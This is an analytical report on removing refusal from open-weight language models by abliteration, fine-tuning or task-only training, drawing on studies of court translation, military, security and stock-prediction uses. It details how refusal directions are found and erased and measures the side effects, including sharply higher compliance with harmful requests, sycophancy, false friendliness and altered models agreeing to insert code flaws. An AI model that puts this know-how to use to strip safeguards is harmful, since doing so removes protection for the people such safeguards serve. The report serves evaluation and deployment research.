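The training data may explain much of the concentration. Many refusals open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". During fine-tuning, each example pushes the model's activations towards the first word of the desired answer, so refusals that start alike push them in largely the same direction.

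Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, expresses the variety of openings as a quantity called stable rank:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

f_k is the share of refusals that start with word k. The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word, and 4 if four words each start a quarter of the refusals. In experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, more varied opening words were associated with a more widely distributed refusal signal and made that signal harder to remove with a single direction. Larger models may behave differently.

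Developers can also deliberately spread refusal across several directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to refuse through redundant directions. Erasing all ten that the researchers had identified raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. How well projection works therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, so an organisation cannot rely on results from a different model.

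### Fine-tuning against refusal

An organisation can instead reverse refusal training with the same method but different examples, which pair requests the model would refuse with direct answers. This can teach the model both to attempt such requests and how to carry them out, but nobody chooses in advance which internal features change.

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three methods on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: fine-tuning on examples, projection, and reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers. All three made the models highly compliant, but fine-tuning changed the internal activations most and did the most damage to general ability. When the researchers restored the original refusal direction, the projected models recovered much of their refusal, the models trained by reinforcement learning some, and the fine-tuned models almost none.

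The comparison probably overstates the damage an organisation should expect from careful fine-tuning. Kabir and Tiganj trained on harmful answers, did not repeat the training with different random seeds, and had to train the fine-tuned models longer to match the compliance of the others. However, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also reports more damage from fine-tuning than from projection, which better preserved the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions.

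Training a model to comply in one field can also weaken its refusals in others. When Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning to reward compliance in a single category of harm, most of the models became compliant across all the categories tested.

### Training only on the task

Task-only training uses good examples of the organisation's work, such as court passages with faithful translations, and does not separately try to suppress refusal. The model may still refuse less often because it learns to complete this kind of task.

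In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) compared task-only training with single-direction projection for defensive security work on three small Qwen2.5 models. The training used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. It improved performance on the security tasks far more than projection did, with much less spillover beyond them, although the spillover test had only ten prompts. The researchers generated the training examples themselves and scored answers with fixed rules, so some of the improvement may come from learning the expected format.

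Task-only training is also hard to separate from training against refusal. In the same study, an adapter meant to suppress refusals had almost the same average results as the task-only adapter. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests a reason: harmless examples can erode safety when they move a model from its initial restraint towards ordinary answering. Training on a translation of a violent court judgment that the model would have refused moves it in this way, while training on a translation of a tax ruling probably doesn't. An organisation can check what share of its training requests the original model refuses. The higher that share, the more its task-only training resembles training against refusal.

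Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when that isn't the goal and the examples are far from any sensitive subject. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on maths problems alone substantially weakened safety in two models, though less than training on harmful material did. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction tends to drift during ordinary fine-tuning, and identifies this drift as one of the main causes of the lost safety.

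### Undoing the change

The options differ in what they alter and in what an organisation needs to keep if it wants to go back:

| Option | What changes | How to undo it | Breadth of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection while the model runs | Activations | Switch it off | One direction, wherever the operator applies it |
| Projection built into the weights | Many weights, along one direction | Restore the original weights | One direction, on every request |
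| Fine-tuning against refusal | Whatever training adjusts | Remove a separate adapter or restore the original weights | Potentially broad and hard to predict |
| Task-only training | Whatever training adjusts | Remove a separate adapter or restore the original weights | Depends on the examples, and can still affect refusal |

Building the projection into the weights changes a large number of them, but removes only one direction, the same one, from each layer's output. The altered weights alone are not enough to reverse the change, because many different original vectors produce the same result after projection.

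Isaac and Gervais classify adapters as irreversible, but whether an adapter can be reversed depends on how an organisation stores it. If the adapter is kept separate, removing it restores the original model exactly. Once it is merged into the weights, the organisation needs a saved copy of the original model to go back.

An organisation can reverse any of these changes in its own copy of the model if it has kept the original weights. Isaac and Gervais prefer temporary interventions for high-risk testing because a laboratory can study the altered behaviour without distributing an altered model. The same approach could suit a court or security team that needs fewer refusals for only some of its work. It could apply a projection or an adapter to those requests and send everything else to the unaltered model. Spillover could still occur on the selected requests, but fewer people would have access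 to the altered behaviour.

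## How much refusal remains after removal

Abliteration ended refusals in the Swiss court study, but the altered military model still refused 29% of the veterans' questions. Both teams used Heretic, a tool that automates abliteration.

| Model | Test | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5,200 court prompts | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Military-tuned gpt-oss-20b | 221 veterans' questions | 96.7 | 29.0 |
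| Military-tuned gpt-oss-20b | 1,500 variations on those questions | 77.4 | 17.4 |
| Military-tuned gpt-oss-20b | 1,047 topic-based questions | 95.3 | 20.6 |

In the court tests by Wuhrmann and colleagues, the original Llama refused roughly 1,000 times in 15,600 answers (three per prompt), and the altered model never refused. But the prompts all come from 100 passages, so up to about 3% of such passages could still cause refusals. The altered model also refused nothing on XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the original had refused 3.6%.

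The military model was EdgeRunner 20B, which FitzGerald and colleagues built on gpt-oss-20b. It refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, barely less than the 97.0% for gpt-oss-20b, although training on a task can reduce refusal. Abliteration then raised the share of questions answered from 3.0% to 69.5%, slightly above the figure for DeepSeek R1, the best unaltered public model in the study.

The remaining 29% was not the lowest rate the researchers could reach. They tried many strengths of edit, and these seven show the pattern:

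| Refused on the tool's general test (%) | Veterans' questions answered (%) |
|---|---|
| 89 | 2.9 |
| 87 | 29.6 |
| 72 | 50.2 |
| 57 | 69.5 |
| 40 | 88.2 |
| 10 | 93.1 |
| 4 | 82.7 |

The main result is the version in the fourth row, because stronger edits reduced accuracy on military tasks more. The general test, which contains no military questions, poorly predicted how many of the veterans' questions the model would answer. When refusals on the general test fell from 89% to 87%, the model answered ten times as many of the veterans' questions. With the strongest edits, refusals on the general test kept falling but the model answered fewer of the veterans' questions, so an organisation using only the general test would have chosen the wrong edit.

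### Why the two results differ

The simplest explanation is the starting point. Llama refused few court prompts to begin with, so a modest change could have been enough. To compare the two edits on one scale, you can turn a refusal rate p into odds:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the military study, the odds of refusal fell by a factor of about 72, from about 29 (0.967/0.033) to about 0.41 (0.290/0.710). The same factor would reduce the court's refusals from 6.8% to about 0.1%, close to the observed zero. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that an edit reduces the odds by a constant factor, but the court's edit need not have been more powerful than the military study's.

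How much refusal remains also depends on the model. An abliterated version of Gemma 3 12B, also made with Heretic, answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8%, so abliteration can work on these questions. Gemma also needed a much smaller change. When each model refused 7% of Heretic's general test, the edit had shifted Gemma's predictions by 0.10 and EdgeRunner 20B's by 1.76, on a measure where 0 means no change. The comparison is rough because FitzGerald and colleagues used a publicly released version of the altered Gemma and did not control how it was made.

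Two features of gpt-oss-20b may explain why it resists, though this is conjecture. First, it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks, and the others may partly compensate for an edit. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, abliterated 24 open-weight models and found that mixture-of-experts models resisted more on average, though their results overlapped heavily with those of the other models. Second, gpt-oss-20b reasons in writing before it answers, which may give it another chance to refuse.

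Two other differences between the studies could also have favoured the court, though neither study tested them. Wuhrmann and colleagues chose their edit by how well it worked on court prompts outside the benchmark that Llama had refused, whereas FitzGerald and colleagues chose theirs using the tool's general requests. Translation also only requires the model to restate a passage that the clerk supplies, while many of the veterans' questions require it to supply the information.

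In November 2026, Young compared five newer models with their predecessors and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove, so a model's release date does not reliably predict how much refusal will remain. Chance also affects the result. When Young repeated ten edits with a different random seed, the share of harmful requests that the altered model refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by 25.2 in one case. Neither the court study nor the military study reports repeating its edit, so another attempt might have left noticeably more or less refusal.

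### Removing refusal in one subject

A security team has no need for a model that complies with every kind of request. Hadetskyi and colleagues work for Cracken AI, which wanted a model for authorised attacks on computer systems, and they tried to remove refusal in cybersecurity alone. Their best result was with Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. These are its refusal rates before and after the edit, on a test the researchers wrote and on one they assembled from public sets:

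| Category | Own test (%) | Public test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity or cybercrime | 100 → 7 | 88 → 51 |
| Misinformation | 100 → 88 | 98 → 74 |
| Illegal goods or activities | 100 → 56 | 91 → 85 |
| Violence | 100 → 75 | not tested |
| Privacy violations | 100 → 44 | not tested |
| Explicit content | 100 → 100 | not tested |
| Chemical and biological | not tested | 100 → 88 |
| Harassment | not tested | 88 → 74 |
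| Copyright | not tested | 50 → 40 |

On the first test, refusal fell much further in cybersecurity than in other categories. On the second, the altered model still refused half of the cybercrime requests, and the gap between categories shrank. The researchers found that the model complied less when requests differed more from the examples they had used to find the refusal direction. Their own test was probably closer to those examples, so the 7% likely underestimates how often the model would refuse new requests.

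Even in the first test, refusals about privacy fell by more than half. The model refused every prompt about explicit content, but there were at most 16 of these, so the result is consistent with a true refusal rate as low as 83%.

Most of the 24 models did not show this selectivity. The same approach, aimed at cybersecurity, reduced refusals about misinformation by an average of 22.3 percentage points and those about cybercrime by only 15.5. Some models lost refusals in every category, and others barely changed. Size did not predict the outcome. Qwen3-8B's largest reduction was 38.9 points, while the larger Qwen3-14B's was 1.4. Hadetskyi and colleagues say that the method of safety training is the best predictor and that the method used for the Qwen3 models gives consistently small reductions. Their own figure for Qwen3-8B contradicts that, so an organisation can't rely on a model's training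 method to predict whether a selective edit will work.

Overlap between refusal directions may explain why selectivity is rare. In five of the models, the cybersecurity direction overlapped with those for other subjects by 0.56 to 0.70, and the directions for violence and illegal goods overlapped by 0.94. Projection leaves 1 − s² of a signal with overlap s, as given earlier, so removing the cybersecurity direction would leave 51–69% of the others, while removing the illegal-goods direction would leave only 12% of the violence direction. Cybersecurity may therefore be an unusually favourable subject for this kind of edit.

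Political refusals may also be separable from refusals of harmful requests. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), who work for the company Multiverse Computing, adjusted the activations of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model as it ran. They report that it stopped refusing politically sensitive questions about China but kept its refusals on JailbreakBench, a public test of harmful requests. They looked for an adjustment that removed enough political refusal while changing ordinary answers as little as possible. Their change is temporary, unlike the permanent edit to Kimi K2.

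### How refusal counts go wrong

All of these rates depend on software that decides what counts as a refusal. Phrase matching, which looks only for stock wording, and judge models, which read the whole reply, make different mistakes:

| Reply | Phrase matching | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| A full answer that ends "I can't recommend this" | Counts a refusal | Usually counts an answer |
| An evasive reply with no stock phrase | Counts an answer | Can catch the evasion if its instructions define it |
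| A full answer with violent detail | Counts an answer | May count a refusal, because the violence triggers its own safety training |

García-Ferrero and colleagues give an example of evasion. The unaltered Qwen model answered a sensitive question with government-friendly prose, including the claim that "Public discourse in China remains vibrant". Phrase matching would record that as an answer because the model did not decline.

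Judge models usually agree with people more than phrase matching does. Joad and colleagues compared both methods with human labels on 401 replies to XSTest. A classifier called WildGuard matched the human labels 96.3% of the time, and phrase matching did so 90.0% of the time. These figures overstate both methods' accuracy, because the researchers left out 49 replies on which the human labelers disagreed. Young cites a harder comparison that scored agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard scored 0.61, phrase matching 0.37, and specially trained judges about 0.81.

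On that same scale, Young found that agreement between phrase matching and WildGuard fell from 0.73 for the original models to 0.40 for the altered ones in the main comparison. When phrase matching covered only the start of each reply, the two methods gave almost the same average refusal rate across 42 altered models, but their rates for a single model differed by seven percentage points on average, with either one sometimes higher. When it covered the whole reply, phrase matching gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because altered models often add a warning late in a long answer. Young had no human labels for these replies, so it isn't clear which method was more accurate.

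Phrase matching is an especially risky measure of success because Heretic also uses it to choose the edit, so an edit can score well by removing the stock phrases without making the model more helpful. The military test also misses evasions that contain no stock phrase, so the altered model may have dodged some of the 69.5% of questions counted as answered. Hadetskyi and colleagues used only phrase matching, so their 7% could also be too low. The court's zero is more reliable because three judges read every reply, though nobody checked their judgments against people's.

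A guard model usually checks whether a reply is unsafe, not whether it is a refusal, so it is not a reliable way to count refusals. In the *Beyond Shallow Alignment* tests of fine-tuned Gemma models, a guard model usually counted fewer refusals of harmless requests than phrase matching did. It counted more (3.2% against 0.4%) in the base model, which had no assistant training and rarely used stock phrases.

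Young recommends having people label a random sample of the replies where the automatic methods disagree, plus a smaller sample of those where they agree. Labeling a hundred disagreements would be enough to estimate an error rate of around 10% to within six percentage points.

### Answers that don't help

A reply can avoid refusal and still be useless. This is clearest in the military study's topic-based questions, some of which have no answer. One is about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic equipment but doesn't identify the ship. The altered model answered 76.0% of this set, and the researchers recorded no case of it declining for lack of information. Llama 4 Scout, an unaltered model, declined for that reason on 12.1%. The altered model probably made up some of its answers, but these still count towards its 76.0%.

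Removing refusal adds little skill. Young reports that in the *Ablating Safety* experiments, projection raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young also cites a study by Carleo and colleagues in which abliterated coding models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but their success rate depended on their size.

Empty or garbled replies seem rare after a moderate edit. Young found them in at most 0.6% of any main model's replies. But about two thirds of the replies that were not refusals hit the length limit, so Young could not tell whether the models would have finished those tasks.

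In the court study, the altered model may have become more useful as well as more willing. The judge flagged 12.3% of the original Llama's summaries for omitting or softening explicit details, but only 3.7% of the altered model's. Wuhrmann and colleagues also read some of the summaries and found that the altered model had kept crucial details the original had left out. They treat the numbers with caution, partly because the two models wrote summaries of different lengths. A longer summary has room for more detail, so the court would need to compare summaries of similar length with their sources to know how much of the improvement came from the edit.

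## Changes in tone, hedging and decisions

Removing refusals can also change how a model answers requests it never refused. It may drop a warning, write longer answers, or reach a different judgement from the same evidence. Few studies measure these changes. In the most detailed one, models predicted share prices.

### How models refuse before any change

People often soften a refusal with an apology, a reason or a hedge such as "I'm not sure I can". In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do the same, using ideas from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in social situations. They sent 200 harmful requests, covering 14 categories of harm, to each of 16 models from six developers, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. A judge model recorded whether each reply did the task and, if not, what reason it gave and how it worded the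 refusal.

The models declined 77% of the time. Their refusals were blunt:

| Feature | Share of refusals (%) |
|---|---|
| Says no explicitly | 90 |
| Gives an ethical or legal reason | 70 |
| Gives no reason | 23 |
| Cites the model's own rules | 6 |
| Offers to help with something else | 55 |
| Provides a safer alternative | 39 |
| Explains before refusing | 3 |
| Hedges the refusal | 0 |

Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024, but in only 0–4% in early 2026. Li and colleagues argue that a refusal blames the user when it gives an ethical reason and the developer when it cites the model's rules. Even when requests concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals described the request as wrong.

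Open-weight models vary more in how they refuse. Llama 3.1 70B gave no reason in 68% of its refusals, while Qwen3 32B gave an ethical reason in at least 75% and apologised in 61%. Removing refusals therefore mostly removes curt, unexplained replies from Llama, but moral judgements from Qwen.

These figures describe replies to harmful requests, so they don't show how models word refusals of harmless requests. The judge model was also less reliable on moral tone than on simpler features. Its labels closely matched people's for apologies (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less so for whether a refusal recommended a morally better course (0.59). A second judge model found only 6 of the 20 recommendations of this kind that people had identified.

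Li and colleagues did not test how users react to these refusals. In a separate experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants viewed refusals less negatively when they came with an explanation. The number of refusals made no significant difference overall. An organisation that keeps some refusals therefore has reason to care about their wording, and can train the model to refuse in a chosen style.

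### Disclaimers and length after removal

In the Swiss court study, abliteration ended Llama's refusals but reduced its disclaimers only from 7.9% to 5.1% of replies. These figures slightly understate the change, because the original model refused 6.8% of requests and so had fewer answers that could include a disclaimer. If all the disclaimers accompanied completed answers, the rate per answer fell from about 8.5% to 5.1%. The altered model also answered passages that the original had refused, which may be the ones most likely to prompt a warning, but the published totals don't show how many of the remaining disclaimers came from those passages.

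The share of softened summaries fell from 12.3% to 3.7%, which is the study's largest change in tone but also its least certain. Wuhrmann and colleagues report that agreement among their three judges about softening was only 0.40 for summaries and 0.05 for translations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

An IT practitioner at the court tried the altered model informally and noticed that its answers were longer. Wuhrmann and colleagues suggest investigating this but publish no measurements of length. Longer answers are a problem for a clerk who asked for a short summary, so the court would need to compare word counts from before and after the edit.

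### Why disclaimers can outlast refusals

The tool that made the court's edit searched for edits that resulted in few refusals and only small changes to the model's other predictions. It did not count disclaimers, so an edit could score perfectly and still leave them in place.

A model may also still recognise objectionable material after it stops refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes erasing a refusal direction in three models. Refusals of harmful requests fell to zero in two and by about half in the third. A simple classifier that detected moral content from the models' activations was perfectly accurate before and after the edit. If the court's Llama behaves similarly, it still recognises when a passage describes something terrible and can flag the passage after translating it.

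Timing may also contribute. Researchers usually calculate the refusal direction from activations at the end of the request, just before the model starts its reply, but a disclaimer can come several hundred words later. This fits Young's observation that altered models often add a warning late in a long answer, though nobody has tested timing as a cause.

Deflections can survive for a similar reason. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, studied harmless requests from users who say they are distressed, which models sometimes answer with sympathy instead of help. Their method adjusts a model's activations as it runs, to counter the shift towards refusal that emotional language causes. On 124 requests with the distress written into the request itself, the adjustment cut open refusals from 7 to 2 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 2 to 1 in Qwen3 8B. Sympathetic deflections fell only from 34 to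 33 and from 36 to 31. The method is gentler than abliteration, so the numbers may not carry over, but they show that a change aimed at refusal can miss replies that never openly refuse.

An organisation that mainly objects to disclaimers may do better with the court's permission prompt, which mostly reduced disclaimers in the unaltered Llama. The prompt and abliteration might work well together, but Wuhrmann and colleagues do not report combining them.

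### The Warsaw stock experiment

The best evidence that abliteration affects more than refusals comes from *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026). Fafuła, an independent researcher, runs a non-commercial simulation of an investment fund in which language models discuss shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. For the experiment, Fafuła saved the simulation's material for 60 companies over 18 weeks in 2026. For each company and week, the material included briefs from four simulated analysts and the transcript of a debate between simulated experts.

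A model then played the fund's research director. It had to predict whether the share would rise or fall, choose a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, and state its confidence from 0 to 1. It also had to write a "confession", one sentence giving the truth against its own decision. Fafuła compared the original and abliterated versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, and each version made every decision five times:

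$$60 \text{ companies} \times 18 \text{ weeks} \times 5 \text{ repeats} \times 4 \text{ models} = 21{,}600 \text{ decisions}$$

All four models received identical prompts, and none refused the task. Since the edit had no refusals to remove here, any difference between an original model and its altered version is a side effect.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 26B (95% interval) | Qwen3 30B (95% interval) |
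|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise (percentage points) | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of confession (words) | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Words of doubt per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |
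| Choice of the one-week horizon (percentage points) | −0.24 (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 (−46.5 to −37.5) |

Both altered models were more optimistic. This is the firmest result, because Fafuła registered the prediction before collecting the data. It also held for large and medium-sized companies, and in 16 of the 18 weeks for each pair of models.

The altered models also wrote longer confessions with a smaller share of words such as "risk" and "uncertainty". But longer sentences can lower a rate per 100 words even if the number of such words stays the same. For Gemma, the rate fell from 3.68 to 2.73 while the confession grew by four words. The number of doubt words would be unchanged if the original confession had L words, where:

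$$3.68\,L = 2.73\,(L + 4), \qquad L \approx 11.5$$

That is a plausible length for one sentence, so the extra words could explain much of Gemma's drop. The same calculation for Qwen, whose rate fell from 3.46 to 1.29, gives an implausible original length of about four words, so Qwen's altered version almost certainly used fewer words of doubt.

Qwen's stated confidence rose by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemma's fell by less than 0.01 on average. However, the share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower grew from 16% to 30%. Neither shift seems to have made the predictions less consistent, as all four models gave the same prediction in all five repeats at least 91% of the time. A user who relied on the altered Gemma's stated confidence would think it less decisive than the original, although it was just as likely to repeat its decision.

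None of the models showed skill at predicting prices. The altered Gemma bet more heavily on a rise than the original did, so on large companies it gained an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when the market fell. The original stayed close to zero in both.

### How far the stock result reaches

The original and altered models received the same evidence, but the altered models predicted a rise more often, even in weeks when the market fell. In those weeks, the gap was 9.0 percentage points for Gemma and 10.3 points for Qwen. The market's overall rise of 15.4% is therefore unlikely to explain the altered models' greater optimism, though a longer period with a sustained fall could change the size of the gap.

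A more serious limit is that Fafuła tested only two altered models. The intervals come from resampling the 18 weeks, so they reflect how much results might vary with different weeks, but not with a third model or another edit of the same two. Side effects might vary between repeated edits as much as the remaining refusals did in Young's tests.

Fafuła concludes that the opposite confidence shifts must come from differences between the original models, because both were edited with the same method. That is plausible, since the overlap between the refusal direction and other directions could differ from model to model. But the exact procedure used by huihui-ai, which published both edited models, is not fully public, and it may have edited them with different strengths or in different layers. The experiment also didn't include a model with a random edit of similar size, so it can't show whether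 the side effects come from removing refusal in particular or would follow any similar-sized change to the weights.

The test was also limited to Polish, one kind of decision, one role and one randomness setting. Nobody has shown that an altered model would be more optimistic about a legal appeal or a suspicious entry in a security log.

Some of the other findings are exploratory. Fafuła had also predicted that abliteration would reduce the share of very low confidence scores, but almost no scores were that low in any of the models. Fafuła was supposed to finalize the list of doubt words before the experiment but did so afterwards. Fafuła discloses both problems in the paper.

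It also describes two technical errors that could have produced false results. An earlier pilot compared an original model with an altered one, each compressed with different software, and its main finding, a loss of expressed doubt, did not hold up with uncompressed models. In the main experiment, the altered Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it. Anyone comparing a model before and after an edit should use the same compression for both versions and check that they receive identical text.

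### Optimism or agreeableness?

Fafuła suggests that the altered models may have become more positive or agreeable in general, rather than more optimistic about shares in particular. Ko's study of political statements, *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), offers some support. It compared original and abliterated versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the subject.

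The models judged pairs of opposing statements, mostly about Taiwan, with a yes or no. One statement in each pair fitted the position of Taiwan's government, and the other that of the People's Republic of China. Ko scored each pair by subtracting one probability from the other:

$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Taiwan's side}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{China's side})$$

A model's score stays the same if it becomes more likely to answer yes to both statements by the same amount. Abliteration changed Bolt's average scores by at most 0.06, mostly while making it answer yes more often to both, so Bolt seems to have become more agreeable without changing which side it favors.

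Qwen responded differently to abliteration, which removed all its refusals about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and moved its scores towards Taiwan's side by 0.21 to 0.34. The altered model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, whether Ko asked in English or in either Chinese script. A four-sentence system prompt had far more effect, raising its scores to between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1. An organisation that wants different political answers therefore needs to test the answers themselves. Ko used heavily compressed versions of both models, and the full versions may behave differently.

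The most direct evidence on flattery comes from *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which suppressed refusal in three models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters and then measured a wide range of other behaviour. The two most consistent changes for the worse were increases in sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) and in attempts to foster a false sense of friendship. The effect on moral judgement varied, with Llama 3.1 8B doing much worse on short ethical dilemmas and Qwen2.5 7B barely changing.

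Siu and colleagues advise treating the results on flattery and friendship as trends. Each test had only 110 prompts, the replies stopped after 64 tokens (roughly 50 words), and the judge model's agreement with people averaged 0.71. Side effects were smaller when the researchers suppressed refusal only for requests that resembled harmful ones. This finding supports using a temporary edit on selected requests, but a court would need another way to choose them, because harmless passages about crimes may resemble harmful requests.

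Refusal and flattery don't always change together. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* by training three Qwen3.5 models on flattering answers with a technique that limits how much flattery they learn. In the largest model, the technique produced 62.0% less sycophancy than ordinary training on the same answers, but only 2.1% more refusal of harmful requests. In the smallest model, refusal fell. However, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found a single internal direction, linked to emotional intensity, that affected both behaviours. The connection seems to depend on the model and on what researchers change, so a drop in refusals is not a reliable measure of how much flattery has increased.

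### Warmth, moralising and persona

Removing refusal can make a model colder as well as more ingratiating. Miao and colleagues also tested a standard removal of the refusal direction on 128 harmless requests that opened with a statement of distress. The original Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged the user's feelings and answered the question in 30 cases, while the altered version did both in 14. The share of requests without a real answer also rose, from 21% to 26%.

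Qwen3 8B kept most of its warmth. The original gave 61 sympathetic answers, and the altered version gave more than 49 while leaving far fewer requests unanswered. Some other ways of reducing refusals made Llama warmer, so the result depends on the model and the method. The opening statements were artificial, such as "My thoughts are racing. I feel deeply distressed", and people may express distress differently when they really need help.

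Removing guardrails can change how a model describes its own internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested this by inserting the internal signal for a concept into Gemma 3 27B and asking the model whether it detected anything. The original model correctly reported the insertion 10.8% of the time, and an abliterated version did so 63.8% of the time. The researchers attribute the increase to the edit weakening a habit, learned in training, of denying thoughts or internal states. False reports also seem to have become more common. An organisation that gives the public access to an altered model should therefore check what the model says about its own thoughts and feelings, since users may take such statements literally.

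There is almost no evidence on moralising. The judges in the court study labelled replies that condemned the people in a case or gave the reader advice, but Wuhrmann and colleagues publish no rates for either version of the model. It is therefore unknown whether the altered Llama lectures users less.

The remaining accounts are anecdotes, including the court practitioner's impression that answers were longer and Samuel Hunter's description to NPR of bubbly enthusiasm for bomb plans. Neither includes a measured comparison with the original model, and the enthusiasm could have come from the original's ordinary training to be cheerful and helpful. An organisation can check its own model by giving both versions the same routine requests and asking staff to compare the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

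## Unsafe compliance and lost accuracy after removal

The edit that stopped the Swiss court's Llama from refusing court passages also made it much more likely to help with harmful requests unrelated to court work. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested the model on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The share of requests it helped with rose from 14.5% before the edit to 55.5% after.

The original model withstood 85.5% of the requests and the altered one 44.5%, so the edit removed about half of the protection.

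A publicly available altered version of the same Llama did even worse, scoring 82.5% on unsafe compliance. The court's own edit had already ended refusals on court prompts, so the public version's extra 27 points would not have helped the court. A weaker edit than the court's might also have been enough. Wuhrmann and colleagues call the loss of safety "tunable", but they report results for only one strength of their own edit.

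XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, using 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous alongside 200 unsafe ones. The altered Llama refused none of the safe prompts, while the original refused about nine. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because the original refused so few and a model that answers everything would also get a perfect score. Together with the HarmBench result, it suggests that the model mostly became less selective about what it answers.

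Protection can also disappear unevenly across subjects, which an average refusal rate can hide. Young's 2026 comparison of newer and older models used 972 harmful prompts, 200 of which requested malicious code. Many of the edited models refused none of those 200, even when they still refused some of the other prompts.

### The five measurements in *Ablating Safety*

Isaac and Gervais measured both the benefits and the harm of removing refusals in a single experiment. They used five quantities, which could also serve as an acceptance test for a rebuilt model:

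- **Refusal:** the share of legitimate security requests that the model refuses.
- **Attempts:** the share of those requests that it tries to answer, however badly.
- **Task score:** the quality of its answers to those requests, from 0 to 1.
- **General score:** the quality of its answers to ordinary requests, from 0 to 1.
- **Unsafe compliance:** the share of harmful requests outside the permitted work that it helps with.

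The test had 60 prompts. Thirty were defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, 20 were general tasks such as arithmetic, and ten were harmful requests outside the permitted work. The researchers ran them on three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. These are the averages:

| Change to the model | Refusal | Task score | General score | Unsafe compliance |
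|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Prompt describing the work as authorised | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Random direction removed | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Trained on general tasks only | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Trained on security tasks only | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
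| Trained against refusal | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Trained against refusal and on general tasks | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

The table omits attempts because Isaac and Gervais define the measure but don't publish its values. They count any non-empty reply that isn't a refusal as an attempt, so an attempts column would add little to the refusal column.

Removing one refusal direction barely improved the task score but raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47. A prompt that described the work as authorised and the removal of a random direction each reduced refusals of security tasks as much as removing the refusal direction did, but neither made the models more willing to help with harmful requests.

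Refusals were never the main reason for the low task score. If a refused task scores zero, the original models' average on the tasks they did attempt was:

$$\frac{0.46}{1 - 0.17} \approx 0.55$$

Ending every refusal without adding any skill would therefore raise the overall score to about 0.55 at most. Training on security tasks raised it to 0.87, so most of that gain must have come from something other than fewer refusals, whether real skill or familiarity with the expected format. A stricter check, which ran the repaired code, covered four tasks on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The original model repaired one correctly and the version trained on security tasks repaired two, but four tasks are too few to show whether the gain came from skill or from familiarity with the format.

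Training on general tasks alone raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.30, although none of the examples concerned security. Developers often mix in such examples to protect a model's general ability. Adding them to the training against refusal did improve the general score, but it also raised unsafe compliance from 0.13 to 0.27.

### How far to trust the figures

The unsafe-compliance figures come from only 30 answers per condition (ten prompts on three models). The original models complied about three times, the models trained on security tasks four times, and those with one direction removed 14 times. The increase from three to 14 is probably real, because unsafe compliance also rose, from zero to 0.53, when Isaac and Gervais repeated the test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with three random seeds. The difference between three and four is a single answer, so the experiment can't show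 whether training on security tasks is as safe as leaving the model alone.

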